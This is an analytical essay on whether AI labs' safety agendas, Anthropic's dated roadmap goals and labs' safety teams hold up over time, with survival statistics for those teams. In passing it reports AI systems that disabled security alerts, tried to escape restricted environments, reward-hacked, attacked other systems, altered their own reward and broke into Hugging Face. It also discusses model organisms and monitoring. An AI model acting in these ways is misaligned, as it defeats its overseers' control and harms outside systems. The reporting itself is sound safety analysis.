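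OpenAI's 2022 agenda was mostly about producing a good training signal. Its recent work focuses much more on what models do once they can act. OpenAI reports that after incidents with a model built for long tasks, it paused the model's internal use, rebuilt its safeguards to monitor whole sequences of actions, and turned the incidents into new tests. Its post on measurement gives more examples from monitoring and audits, including an agent that disabled security alerts and models that tried to escape their restricted environments. OpenAI gives no figures for calculating what share of its alignment research this work makes up.

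Many of these omissions occurred because companies had not yet turned their models into agents with tools and access to real systems. In 2022 OpenAI could still write that language models "aren't independent agents". Control, monitoring and multi-agent behaviour became urgent once that changed. An agenda is a poor guide to work that depends on a product nobody has built yet. The problems were less new, since in 2018 Leike and colleagues had described agents that disable their monitoring or break out of containment.

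Labs also sometimes take up work that they had admitted neglecting. In 2022, OpenAI acknowledged two gaps in its research, robustness and interpretability. In 2025, it said it was exploring ways to use computing power directly to make models more robust and reliable. Neither the 2025 statement nor the 2026 post lists interpretability as a research direction, though OpenAI may still have done some.

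### Anthropic's conditional plan

Anthropic's 2023 agenda differed from the others in making the mix of work depend on how hard alignment would prove to be, which nobody knew. If existing methods turned out to be nearly sufficient, Anthropic might shift its effort towards policy and the wider social effects of AI. If the difficulty was intermediate, it would develop safe training methods, refining Constitutional AI if the problem was fairly easy and relying on mechanistic interpretability if it was fairly hard. If alignment was practically unsolvable, Anthropic would collect evidence of this and try to stop the development of dangerous systems.

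To test such a plan, an outsider has to know which case the lab believes it is in. That information is scarce. One of the few sources is *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay from late 2025 that an Anthropic researcher adapted from an internal document. In early 2024 the researcher had estimated the chance of catastrophe from three possible sources of misalignment:

- 5 to 10 per cent from the initial training on text;
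- 10 to 15 per cent from later training that accidentally favours a misaligned persona;
- 20 to 25 per cent from training on long tasks in the real world, where gaining power and resources helps an agent to succeed.

Nearly two years later, the researcher had cut the first figure to between 1 and 5 per cent. Misaligned personas had appeared, but only in forms that were easy to detect, and labs had done too little training on long real-world tasks to learn much about the largest risk. The researcher thought current models were fairly well aligned but still considered it quite possible that the alignment problem was as hard as the Apollo programme. In the view of this one well-placed employee, two and a half years of evidence had not settled how hard the problem was.

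While it is unclear which case applies, the plan implies keeping roughly the same broad portfolio, and Anthropic has kept five of its six directions. But a lab with no conditional plan might have done the same, so this is weak evidence that Anthropic followed its plan.

Anthropic also made the plan hard to refute, because its description fits both keeping the portfolio and changing it. The company warned that the worst case might look like the best one until very powerful systems exist, and said it should always act as though the worst case were possible unless it had enough evidence to the contrary. It also said it had "little attachment" to its current plans and expected to adjust its resources rapidly.

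Outsiders can still test Anthropic's plan in two ways. If Anthropic ever announces that alignment is easy, or close to impossible, they can check whether the promised shift follows. Until then, they can examine the reasons for smaller changes. Under the plan, Anthropic should move people because it has learned something about how hard alignment is, so a forecaster can record whether Anthropic attributes each announced change to evidence of that kind or to something else, such as a product deadline.

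Anthropic's plan matters little to a short-term forecast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that over two years there is a 5 per cent chance that Anthropic declares alignment easy, a 5 per cent chance that it declares alignment nearly impossible, and a 90 per cent chance that it does neither. Suppose also that the chance of it dropping a main research direction is 60 per cent in the easy case, 70 per cent in the near-impossible case and 15 per cent otherwise. The overall chance is 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.15, or 20 per cent. A forecaster who ignored the plan and used 15 per cent would be only 5 percentage points too low.

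### Does broad wording explain the result?

In the table, 70 per cent of directions continue under their own names, compared with 20 per cent of methods. Counting renamed and merged items as survivors raises the figures to 90 and 47 per cent. Either way, directions seem to last much longer. A sceptic would reply that this has little to do with commitment, because a phrase like "scalable oversight" is broad enough to cover almost any later project.

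The labs could have produced much the same record with no commitment to their directions, which gives the sceptic considerable support. If a direction is only a label for five methods, about as many as Anthropic listed under scalable oversight, and each method has an independent 20 per cent chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. The table shows 70 per cent. With the looser count, four methods with a 47 per cent chance each would give 92 per cent, compared with 90 per cent in the table.

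This calculation is crude. Methods in one direction often fail together, for instance when a key researcher leaves, which would lower the direction's expected survival. Directions also gain new methods, which would raise it. Twenty directions are too few to tell how much these effects offset each other.

Of Anthropic's 19 articles from 2026, 12 belong, on a fairly strict reading, to a direction that the company named in 2023. A broader reading could include another five by placing monitoring and control under scalable oversight, personas under generalisation, character tests under automated red-teaming, and organisations of agents under dangerous failure modes. It would still exclude the two articles on misuse. The classification of about a quarter of the articles therefore depends on how broadly the reader interprets the 2023 directions.

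The work under a heading can change while the heading stays the same. In 2023, "understanding generalisation" mainly meant tracing a model's outputs back to its training data. The May 2026 articles under that heading are about how far the effects of alignment training spread to new situations. The two questions are related, but a specialist in the first would not automatically be qualified to work on the second.

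A published research direction can visibly fail, as process-oriented learning and formal verification did. Both describe a particular way of working, whereas "testing" and "interpretability" are broad enough to survive almost any change of plan. The directions most likely to last are therefore often those whose survival is least informative about what a lab's researchers will be doing. A forecast is more useful if the forecaster specifies, before the period starts, which projects would count as continuing the direction and what share of the team's published work they must make up.

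## Checking goals that carry dates

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets deadlines for its goals, so readers can tell when one is late, which they can't do with an agenda that has no dates. Anthropic's public log of changes shows which goals the company met, moved or gave up.

### Where the roadmap came from

The roadmap is part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks that the company first published in September 2023. In the original policy, Anthropic promised to introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of capability, and implied that it would pause development if it could not. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the implied pause and introduced the roadmap.

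When Anthropic (2026) announced the new version, it reported both successes and failures of the old one. The policy had led the company to build better defences against people seeking help with chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months. But the capability levels proved ambiguous. Claude models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, while slower laboratory studies did not establish that it was high. Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic hoped, and the company doubted that one company could achieve the strictest safeguards alone.

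*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the industry. The roadmap covers Anthropic's own plans, and the company calls its goals ambitious but achievable, and "not hard commitments". The policy still requires Anthropic to maintain a roadmap, report whether it meets the goals and set new ones when it does. Anthropic must also discuss changes and missed goals in its Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models every three to six months.

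A forecaster can therefore rely on the roadmap continuing to exist more than on any goal in it. Anthropic revised its scaling policy four times between April and July 2026, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still has a section on the roadmap.

### Twelve goals in eight months

Anthropic removes finished goals from the roadmap, so outsiders have to reconstruct the February list. Anthropic's archive has the February wording of five goals, and three others are still on the roadmap, for a total of eight. Zvi Mowshowitz listed six of them with their dates in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, soon after the policy came out, and all six dates match the reconstructed list. The two he left out were both due on 1 April, and Anthropic (2026) reported completing them in a policy notice the next day. There is no sign that Anthropic quietly removed a goal or backdated a deadline.

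The table covers all eight, plus two that Anthropic added in April and two from October. The two "moonshot" security projects count separately because they had different deadlines, although Anthropic lists them under one heading.

| Goal | Area | Added | Original date | Position on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch "moonshot" security projects | Security | February | 1 April 2026 | Completed; logged 2 April |
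| Report on data retention | Safeguards | February | 1 April 2026 | Completed 29 March; no successor |
| Proposals for policymakers | Policy | February | 1 July 2026 | Completed; logged 8 July |
| Uphold Claude's constitution | Alignment | February | 1 October 2026 | Reworded 10 July; retired 19 October |
| Red-teaming that matches outside testers | Safeguards | February | 1 January 2027 | Completed 6 October |
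| Automated attack investigations | Safeguards | February | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Monitoring of all internal AI development | Several | February | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Broad improvement in security | Security | February | 1 July 2027 | Open; widened 19 October |
| Moonshot: secure research environment, phase 1 | Security | April | 15 May 2026 | Postponed to 30 September; "broadly achieved" |
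| Moonshot: provable inference | Security | April | 30 September 2026 | Completed 30 September |
| Proposal on embedded evaluators | Policy | October | 15 December 2026 | Open |
| Framework for the pace of AI development | Policy | October | 15 January 2027 | Open |

The widened goal now includes the physical security of data centres and the security of their computing platforms. Anthropic says it archives goals it has "meaningfully modified", but the archive has no earlier version of this one, so outsiders can't compare the old and new lists in detail.

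### What counted as finished

Dated goals can change before they are due, as happened with Anthropic's secure research environment. Anthropic wanted to simulate, on a small scale, how its researchers would work under extreme security, with isolated networks and matching physical controls. Phase 1 required only an inventory of the necessary components and a first estimate of costs and timelines. Ten days before the May deadline, Anthropic postponed the deadline by four and a half months, explaining that it had moved the resources to its broad security goal. It also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years.

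In October Anthropic reported that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components". It had built a prototype and an inventory, and had spent most of its effort measuring how much the restrictions would slow people down. It had not focused on physical security, "in favor of other work". Its doubts about isolation had apparently eased, since it now planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

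The May version of the roadmap gave the new deadline for this phase as 15 September. In late July, Anthropic corrected it to 30 September, calling the earlier date a typing error. Anyone who had copied the date from the goal itself in June, without reading the log, would have mistaken the correction for a second postponement.

The other moonshot was provable inference, a way of signing a model's outputs so that Anthropic can verify which weights (the numbers learned in training) produced them. It was not among the seven candidate projects in the February goal, although the goal's wording allowed for others. Anthropic reported a working prototype on its production systems.

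The red-teaming goal had the clearest test, and it is the only completed goal on the list that Anthropic judged by measured performance against a rival. Anthropic pays outsiders to find ways around its classifiers, the filters that block help with dangerous weapons, and it wanted an internal method at least as good as all of them combined. It compared an automated system with the outsiders on eight questions and three generations of classifiers, or 24 combinations. The system beat the best human submission in 23 and tied in one. It took one or two days, while the outsiders had taken weeks or months. The February goal covered chemical and biological weapons, but the reported comparison covered only biological ones.

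Other goals required only a document. The data-retention report dealt with customers who pay for "zero data retention", which makes misuse harder to detect. The goal's introduction promised new roadmap goals based on the report, but its details let Anthropic announce instead that it would not set any, which it did on 5 May. Anthropic explained that it had begun a major project on data retention for certain future models, and that other internal processes would keep the work moving. If so, a forecaster who took the goal's disappearance as a loss of interest would have been wrong, because the work was growing.

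Anthropic can also meet the new policy goal on the pace of AI development without publishing a proposal, as long as it publishes an explanation of why it decided against one. The probability that Anthropic will meet this goal should therefore be high, but it is little guide to whether a proposal will appear.

### The retired alignment goal

Anthropic retired only one of the roadmap's goals, "Upholding Claude's Constitution", which was also the roadmap's only alignment goal. It combined keeping the public constitution up to date, checking training data against it, assessing how models behave, and testing whether those assessments could be fooled.

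Anthropic reported success on two of these goals. It kept the constitution current, and its automated alignment assessment now uses conformity with the constitution as a core measure. All the recent system cards, the reports that accompany new models, have included evidence from interpretability. In February, Anthropic had "high confidence" in the rest of the assessment work but only "moderate confidence" in the interpretability, which might take longer than a model's release schedule allowed.

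Anthropic tested its alignment assessments less than it had intended, by its own account. One way to test an assessment is to deliberately train a misaligned model, called a model organism, and check whether the assessment detects the misalignment. Anthropic had promised to test its alignment arguments "thoroughly" and acknowledged that its exercises up to February were too limited to qualify. In October it said it had run such tests and published the findings, "though not as extensively as we had intended". It gave no figures, so the size of the shortfall is unknown.

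Anthropic started the check on training data and then stopped running it routinely. It had examined a representative sample of the data and rewards used in the later stages of training for egregious conflicts with the constitution that Claude itself could detect. Anthropic says the check found nothing that existing reviews were not already catching. A recent repeat on another sample again flagged nothing.

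That is a good reason to drop a check, provided the check could have found a serious problem. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘*, a Japanese news report, describes a separate review of Anthropic's production training environments, for which the company froze changes to them for about a month in April 2026. More than 10 per cent of the environments had faults such as broken tasks, wrong settings or openings for reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward through a loophole instead of doing the task.

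Anthropic then trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed reward hacking. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its restricted environment, attack other systems and alter its own reward. Before this training, the model had behaved far less dangerously.

The two reviews are consistent. A task can have a loophole without visibly conflicting with the constitution, and the April review may be one of the existing processes Anthropic had in mind. But a clean result from the constitution check did not mean that the training was sound. Anthropic did not publish the size of the sample or how often the check caught faults planted in the sample, so outsiders can't tell whether the check was redundant or too weak.

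On 19 October Anthropic retired the alignment goal "in its current form" while it considered which goals are most effective for alignment. It kept only the 90-day rule for updating the public constitution, which has no end date. The same day, it added two dated policy goals and expanded the security goal. Alignment was then the only area without a dated goal of its own, although the company-wide monitoring goal includes watching AI systems for concerning behaviour.

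The way Anthropic wrote the goal probably explains part of the difference. Most of the goals it completed had a definite end result, such as a report, a prototype or a win in a comparison. The alignment goal was mainly to keep doing things systematically and thoroughly, so it had no obvious end date. Its retirement is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic cares less about alignment. Some of the company's larger decisions were also never in the roadmap. For example, no dated goal covered the delay of its next training run from November to January, which Mathur reports was partly meant to strengthen alignment.

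### Two denominators

By 19 October, Anthropic had reported achieving 6 of the 12 goals, or 50 per cent. That figure understates its performance, because the five open goals were not yet due. Of the six goals whose deadlines had passed, it reported achieving five, or 83 per cent. This second count excludes the red-teaming goal, which Anthropic reported achieving before its deadline. Including it would give six out of seven but would bias the sample, because goals due in 2027 would then count if they were achieved early but not if they were still unfinished.

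A separate measure, the share of goals that changed, shows whether plans last. Three of the 12 goals (25 per cent) changed in date or substance: the secure research environment, the alignment goal and the broad security goal. The broad security goal counts as changed, even though it became more ambitious, because finishing the old list would no longer be enough. Of the six goals that had come due, two (33 per cent) had changed. Anthropic recorded the other four, which were unchanged, as complete on time or within about a week of their deadlines.

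Two changes among six goals give only a rough estimate of how often such goals change. If the goals were independent and equally likely to change, the exact 95 per cent confidence interval for that rate would run from about 4 to 78 per cent. But they were not independent. Anthropic postponed one goal to speed up another, and made 5 of the log's 12 entries on a single day.

The goals that came due first were probably the easier ones. Anthropic had called itself "highly confident" about both April goals, which required it to choose some projects and write a report. Monitoring all internal AI development is a much bigger job. For alignment, the record is one goal retired out of one, which is too small a sample to support a rate of 100 per cent. The count also depends on how Anthropic grouped its goals. If it had listed the four parts of the alignment goal separately, the log would have shown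 two achieved, one partly achieved and one discontinued.

All of this evidence comes from eight months at Anthropic, so it can't show how OpenAI or Google DeepMind would treat a similar list, or how Anthropic will treat its own list once it is no longer new.

### Anthropic marks its own work

Every result in the table relies on Anthropic's own judgement. The company "considers" its policy framework to fulfil one goal and "believes" it broadly achieved another. As GovAI's analysts Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund point out, Anthropic sets its own goals, assesses its own progress and decides what to redact. The policy provides for an outside review about once a year, but only of whether Anthropic followed its procedures. A reviewer could confirm that the company kept a log without checking whether the red-teaming comparison was fair.

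Nobody has published an outside review of the roadmap's results. The closest check covers a different document, Anthropic's Risk Report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for the independent evaluator METR, examines the company's August arguments about misalignment. The reviewers describe it as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

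### Do goals that bind nobody matter?

Mowshowitz objected that version 3.0 had no firm commitments. He saw nothing wrong with aspirational goals alongside binding ones, but Anthropic could change any part of the policy, so relying on any of it meant trusting the company. He advised readers to treat the policy as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He also thought that looser promises would put less pressure on other labs.

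Williams and Freund also reacted negatively at first, mainly because Anthropic had dropped the implied pause. They became more positive after a closer look. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred honesty about this to a promise the company would not keep. They also thought the roadmap's near-term goals made progress easier to judge than the old policy's vague higher safety levels did. But they suggested that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing or investment for each goal. This would also help forecasters, who might see a cut in staff before a missed deadline.

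Anthropic's main defence is that some promises make sense only if its competitors make them too, because if it alone stopped to build safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace. It also wants goals that are hard but possible, because it thinks such goals get departments to work together. Williams and Freund add a less flattering reason for the change. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a high capability level could have forced Anthropic into very expensive measures, so it had an incentive not to declare it. Binding roadmap goals could create the same problem. If missing a target has serious consequences, a company will be tempted to set easier targets or mark itself generously.

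The disagreement is about whether a public date makes Anthropic do work that it would otherwise have put off. Nobody can tell from the log, because it doesn't record what the company would have done without a roadmap. Anthropic might have finished its red-teaming system by October anyway. Both sides can cite the alignment goal. Critics can point out that Anthropic fell short on part of it, withdrew it and faced no penalty. Defenders can reply that the company admitted the shortfall in public, which it had little need to do.

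Anthropic promised to "strive to avoid" making goals less ambitious merely because it couldn't carry them out. The postponement in May looks consistent with that, since Anthropic moved resources to other security work. The October retirement is harder to judge, because Anthropic did not explain why it had done less testing than it intended.

Anthropic introduced its Risk Reports together with the roadmap. Mowshowitz was sceptical of them at first, but in *Anthropic Risk Report*, about the August edition, he admitted that he had been wrong, because the company was disclosing alarming things it could have kept to itself. That is some reason to trust Anthropic's accounts of its own failures, though he was presuming that it had not left out the worst.

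*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, October 2026) describes an exchange in which the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed the abandoned commitments among his complaints, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied at length.

### OpenAI's automated research intern

OpenAI also set dated targets for what its models could do. In *Sam Altman says openai will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*, Bellan (2025) reported that Altman, the company's chief executive, said in an October 2025 livestream that OpenAI was on track to have an "intern-level research assistant" by September 2026 and a fully automated researcher by 2028. The first target was 11 months away, compared with four years for the Superalignment target.

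On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of building an AI research intern. It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A forecaster should record that OpenAI met the target in the month it had promised.

OpenAI set the target and also decided when it had met it, as with Anthropic's roadmap. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI had used its own metrics. The phrase "intern-level" doesn't specify a pass mark, and much of the published evidence is about how heavily researchers used the system. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this ratio measures how much work people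 hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

OpenAI also reported that agents were succeeding at more of the tasks researchers gave them, but people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. These results fit a definition of "automated" that includes human direction, but not a stricter one.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its controls, but it still announced on time that it had met the target.

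Bellan reported the next deadline, for an automated researcher, as "by 2028", while OpenAI now gives March 2028. OpenAI probably didn't postpone it, because eWeek, citing Engadget, traces the March date to October 2025 as well. But someone who saved only the earlier headline could declare the target missed in January 2028, two months before OpenAI's own deadline.

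## How long teams and resource promises last

In July 2023, OpenAI set a four-year deadline for solving a research problem and committed a new team and a share of its computing power to the work. The team lasted ten months. Staff and computers cost a company more than a statement of intent, so job seekers and funders tend to treat them as the most reliable part of a plan. Whether they should depends on how long such teams usually last and whether anyone can check that the promised resources arrived.

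### The Superalignment team

OpenAI's post *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023) argued that methods such as RLHF would fail for AI systems much smarter than people, because people could not supervise them reliably. OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then scale up its work with vast amounts of computing power. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder, would lead the team with Jan Leike.

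The team planned three steps. It would first look for a way to train models on tasks that people find hard to judge, partly through scalable oversight. It would then check the trained model by automating the search for bad behaviour and suspicious internal computation. Finally, it would deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its checks caught them. OpenAI expected these priorities to "evolve substantially", so a change in the research would have been consistent with the plan. OpenAI also set itself a demanding standard, which included convincing other researchers that the problem was solved.

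In December 2023, the team published its best-known result, from experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that a lack of computing power held back more ambitious ideas.

A little over a fifth of the four years had passed when Sutskever and Leike both left in mid-May 2024. Leike wrote as he left that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". According to Kahn, OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them.

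Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024) reports, however, that OpenAI told Bloomberg it was integrating the safety team more deeply across its research. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) adds that, according to the company, the integration had begun "weeks ago". If so, OpenAI had started to break up the team before the public knew that its leaders were leaving, and their exit may have been as much a result of the decision as a cause.

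### Twenty per cent of what?

OpenAI had promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date", where compute means processing capacity, mainly specialised chips. About six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to that much. The team drew on the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI reviewed every quarter, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between reviews. The sources were anonymous, some because they feared losing their shares in the company, and OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment. The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. One said it went back to the team's first days.

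Nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023. If it owed the team 20 units every year, about 17 were due by the time it closed the team ten months later. If it owed 20 units spread evenly over four years, about 4 were due. One source even thought the promise might allow 1 or 2 per cent for the first three years and the bulk in the fourth, in which case OpenAI might have been on schedule after giving the team less than 1 unit.

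The wording left two more gaps. OpenAI pledged the compute to the problem of aligning superintelligence and expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted work done elsewhere in the company towards the pledge. The pledge was also for a fixed amount, a fifth of the July 2023 total. If OpenAI's capacity had doubled every year, that amount would have been little more than 1 per cent of the total four years later.

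The refused requests are therefore stronger evidence of low priority than the missed percentage, because they show what managers did when the team competed with other work for chips and don't depend on how anyone reads the promise. A forecaster using such a pledge should find out who will receive the resources, by when, and who will report the figures. OpenAI didn't fully specify any of these in its announcement. Its pledge is also the only numerical compute pledge among the plans discussed here, so it can't be used to estimate a base rate.

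### Which other teams to count

News reports about OpenAI often group Superalignment with two teams that did rather different work. One of them, AGI Readiness, advised executives and the board on how prepared the company and the world were for very capable AI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024. He wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that he wanted more independence and more freedom to publish, and that OpenAI would split the team's members among other teams.

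OpenAI announced the Mission Alignment team on 25 September 2024. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the original report of its closure, said that the company had disbanded it "in recent weeks" and moved its seven employees elsewhere. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* dates the closure to February 2026 and misleadingly calls the team Superalignment's successor. According to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, OpenAI described the team as a support unit that explained the company's mission to employees and the public. Neither report describes any alignment research by the team.

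These closures alone can't show how long safety teams usually last, because they leave out the teams that survived. techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), a news item reposted that December, names two other groups that existed by then: Safety Systems, which worked on the safe deployment of models, and Preparedness, which assessed models for severe risks. Safety Systems has since had three heads. In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under a research executive, but it appointed an interim head of Safety Systems, so the team counts as surviving.

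Preparedness is harder to classify. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July and given its subjects to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) apologised for its earlier story and wrote that the only change was that the team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, had left that role. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) noted that OpenAI had not disputed the division of responsibilities and the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report. The rule proposed earlier requires a company statement or two reports with separate sources. Engadget and TNW both relied on the Financial Times, so Preparedness stays on the list of surviving teams.

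Shah and colleagues reported in 2024 that Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team had grown by 39 per cent in 2023 and by another 37 per cent in the first part of 2024, nearly doubling overall. The team was still recruiting in July 2026. Members of Anthropic's alignment team wrote the recommendations of January 2025, and the team's blog was still active in July 2026. Anthropic's interpretability team published notes on its priorities in 2024 and in December 2026.

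The table gives the earliest and latest dates on which each team appears in these records. "By" before a date means that the team already existed then and may have been much older.

| Team | Lab | First date | Last date | Months observed | Still existed at last date? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier alignment team | OpenAI | Unknown | July 2023 | Unknown | No, absorbed into Superalignment |
| Superalignment | OpenAI | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 | No |
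| AGI Readiness | OpenAI | Unknown | October 2024 | Unknown | No |
| Mission Alignment | OpenAI | September 2024 | Early 2026 | 16 | No |
| Safety Systems | OpenAI | By December 2023 | July 2026 | 31 | Yes, with a new reporting line |
| Preparedness | OpenAI | By December 2023 | August 2026 | 32 | Yes, but disputed |
| AGI Safety and Alignment | Google DeepMind | By August 2024 | July 2026 | 23 | Yes |
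| Interpretability | Anthropic | By end of 2024 | December 2026 | 23 | Yes |
| Alignment | Anthropic | By January 2025 | July 2026 | 18 | Yes |

The first row shows that a team can end because a company wants more of its work. OpenAI moved researchers from its previous alignment team into Superalignment and advertised to hire more.

### Estimating survival when most teams are still alive

Seven of the nine teams were observed for a measurable period, and five of those seven were still open on their last recorded date. Statisticians call such cases *censored observations*. For example, Anthropic's alignment team has lasted at least 18 months, but its final lifespan is unknown. Averaging only the two closed teams would give 13 months, which is too short because it ignores the teams that survived. Counting the other five as closed on their last recorded dates would give 22 months, which is also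 too short.

The usual solution, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, counts each team for as long as it was observed. Superalignment closed after ten months, and the other six of the seven teams observed that long survived. Mission Alignment closed after 16 months, and the other five of the six teams observed that long survived. The estimated chance of lasting longer than 16 months is therefore 6/7 × 5/6, or 71 per cent. None of the seven closed later, so the estimate is the same at two years.

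Here the estimate equals the raw share of surviving teams, because no surviving team dropped out of observation before the second closure. If the record of Anthropic's alignment team had stopped at 12 months, only five teams would have been under observation at 16 months, and the estimate would have been 6/7 × 4/5, or 69 per cent. Anthropic's team would still have counted for the 12 months it was known to exist.

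A monthly hazard rate is easier to apply to other periods. Two of the seven teams closed over a total of 153 team-months, so the rate is 2/153, or 1.3 per cent a month. The chance of a team closing within a year is 1 − (1 − 2/153)¹², or about 15 per cent. Over two years it is 27 per cent, close to the 29 per cent from the other method.

These figures are very rough because they are based on only two closures. If closures happen independently and at a constant rate, the 95 per cent interval for the yearly chance of closure runs from about 2 to 43 per cent. If Preparedness closed at the end of July 2026, which is disputed, the yearly chance rises to about 21 per cent, and the Kaplan–Meier survival estimate at 31 months falls from 71 to 36 per cent, because only two teams had been observed for that long. Adding the two closed teams with unknown starting dates, and assuming each lasted two years,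 would also raise the yearly chance to about 21 per cent.

Both measurable closures happened at OpenAI, which supplies 89 of the 153 team-months and has a closure rate of about 24 per cent a year. The other two labs had no closures in 64 team-months, but there was about a one in four chance of that even if their teams were closing at OpenAI's rate. Journalists also follow OpenAI's departures closely and may miss quiet closures elsewhere. In 2024 Shah and colleagues mentioned a sister team at Google DeepMind called Voices of All in Alignment, which worked on models that respect different values and viewpoints. Because that team was seen only once, it contributes no months to the table, whatever happened to it later.

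The bigger problem is that the table's records for five of its seven teams begin an unknown time after the teams formed. If new teams are the most likely to close, the table leaves out the riskiest months for those five. Superalignment and Mission Alignment are the only two with known launch dates, and both closed within a year and a half. A forecaster should therefore use a rate above 15 per cent a year for a team that a lab has just announced, and perhaps slightly below 15 per cent for one that has already lasted several years. Two launches are too few to show how much higher the rate for new teams should be, so that remains a matter of judgement.

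Even at the lower rate of 1.3 per cent a month, a team has only a 53 per cent chance of lasting 48 months. Before considering anything particular to the lab, a forecaster would therefore give the team named in a new four-year plan about even odds of still existing when the plan ends.

### Where the work went

OpenAI kept some of the Superalignment team's research. Its later documents still cover scalable oversight and automated searches for bad behaviour, but do not list interpretability as a research direction (see the comparison of agendas). OpenAI also still plans to automate research, but the automated research intern it plans for September 2026 is meant for AI research in general, while the 2023 plan was for an automated *alignment* researcher.

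Anthropic has worked on some of the same problems. Leike joined the company in May 2024, and in April 2026 it published an article on supervising strong models with weak ones, the subject of the Superalignment experiments. He is not responsible for all the overlap with OpenAI's plan, because Anthropic's March 2023 agenda already included deliberately training bad traits into small models, four months before OpenAI announced the team.

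OpenAI's emphasis also changed when the team closed. Kahn summarises a post in which Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, put much more weight on testing models then in development than on theoretical ways to make more powerful future models safe. The post is better evidence of a change in research priorities than the closure is, because it concerns what researchers would do next.

Researchers also continued to leave after OpenAI had reassigned them. According to Fortune (2024), about 16 of some 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained by late August 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the departures as people "individually giving up". The loss of nearly half is well above the one-quarter threshold suggested earlier. An outsider who believed OpenAI had only spread the work across the company would have overestimated how many people were still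 doing it.

More is known about where AGI Readiness's staff and projects went. Brundage wrote that its economic research group would move to Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist. The other members went to various teams, and Brundage arranged to transfer some projects to Mission Alignment, which closed about 16 months later. Brundage planned to continue his policy research at a non-profit. Another member also left and told colleagues that there seemed to be no place at OpenAI for the same kind of work.

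OpenAI said that the Mission Alignment team's job of explaining the company's purpose had become part of everyone's work. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" but had left by mid-August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

These cases suggest that forecasters should put a higher probability on a project shrinking when the company announces only that the work now belongs to everyone than when it names the person taking over, as OpenAI did with economic research. Outsiders can check a year later whether a named person's group has published anything, but they have nobody's output to check if the work belongs to everyone.

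### Is spreading the work out a way of ending it?

Companies have a serious argument for closing separate safety teams. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in July 2026 that safety work should shape decisions about models and launches earlier and more directly. A central team may see a model only when it is nearly finished, and TNW notes that it can become a place where others file warnings and forget them. Google DeepMind's experience supports this argument, because its original team survived while work on severe risks spread across Google and, as Shah and Farquhar report, expanded substantially.

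Critics reply that a separate team can defend its budget and takes part in decisions. Superalignment's history only partly supports them. It was a separate team co-led by a co-founder, and it still didn't get the chips it had been promised. Kahn's sources thought that only Sutskever had enough influence to win the argument over compute, and they said he had played no part in directing the team since November 2023. Without him, being a separate team gave Superalignment little protection.

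The disagreement is therefore less about the organization chart than about whether someone with authority still wants the work done. Google DeepMind kept a core group of specialists while other teams joined the work, whereas OpenAI dispersed its specialists. A forecaster who hears that a lab is "integrating" its safety research should find out whether it is keeping a core group of specialists or dispersing them.

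### Leaders and what their exits reveal

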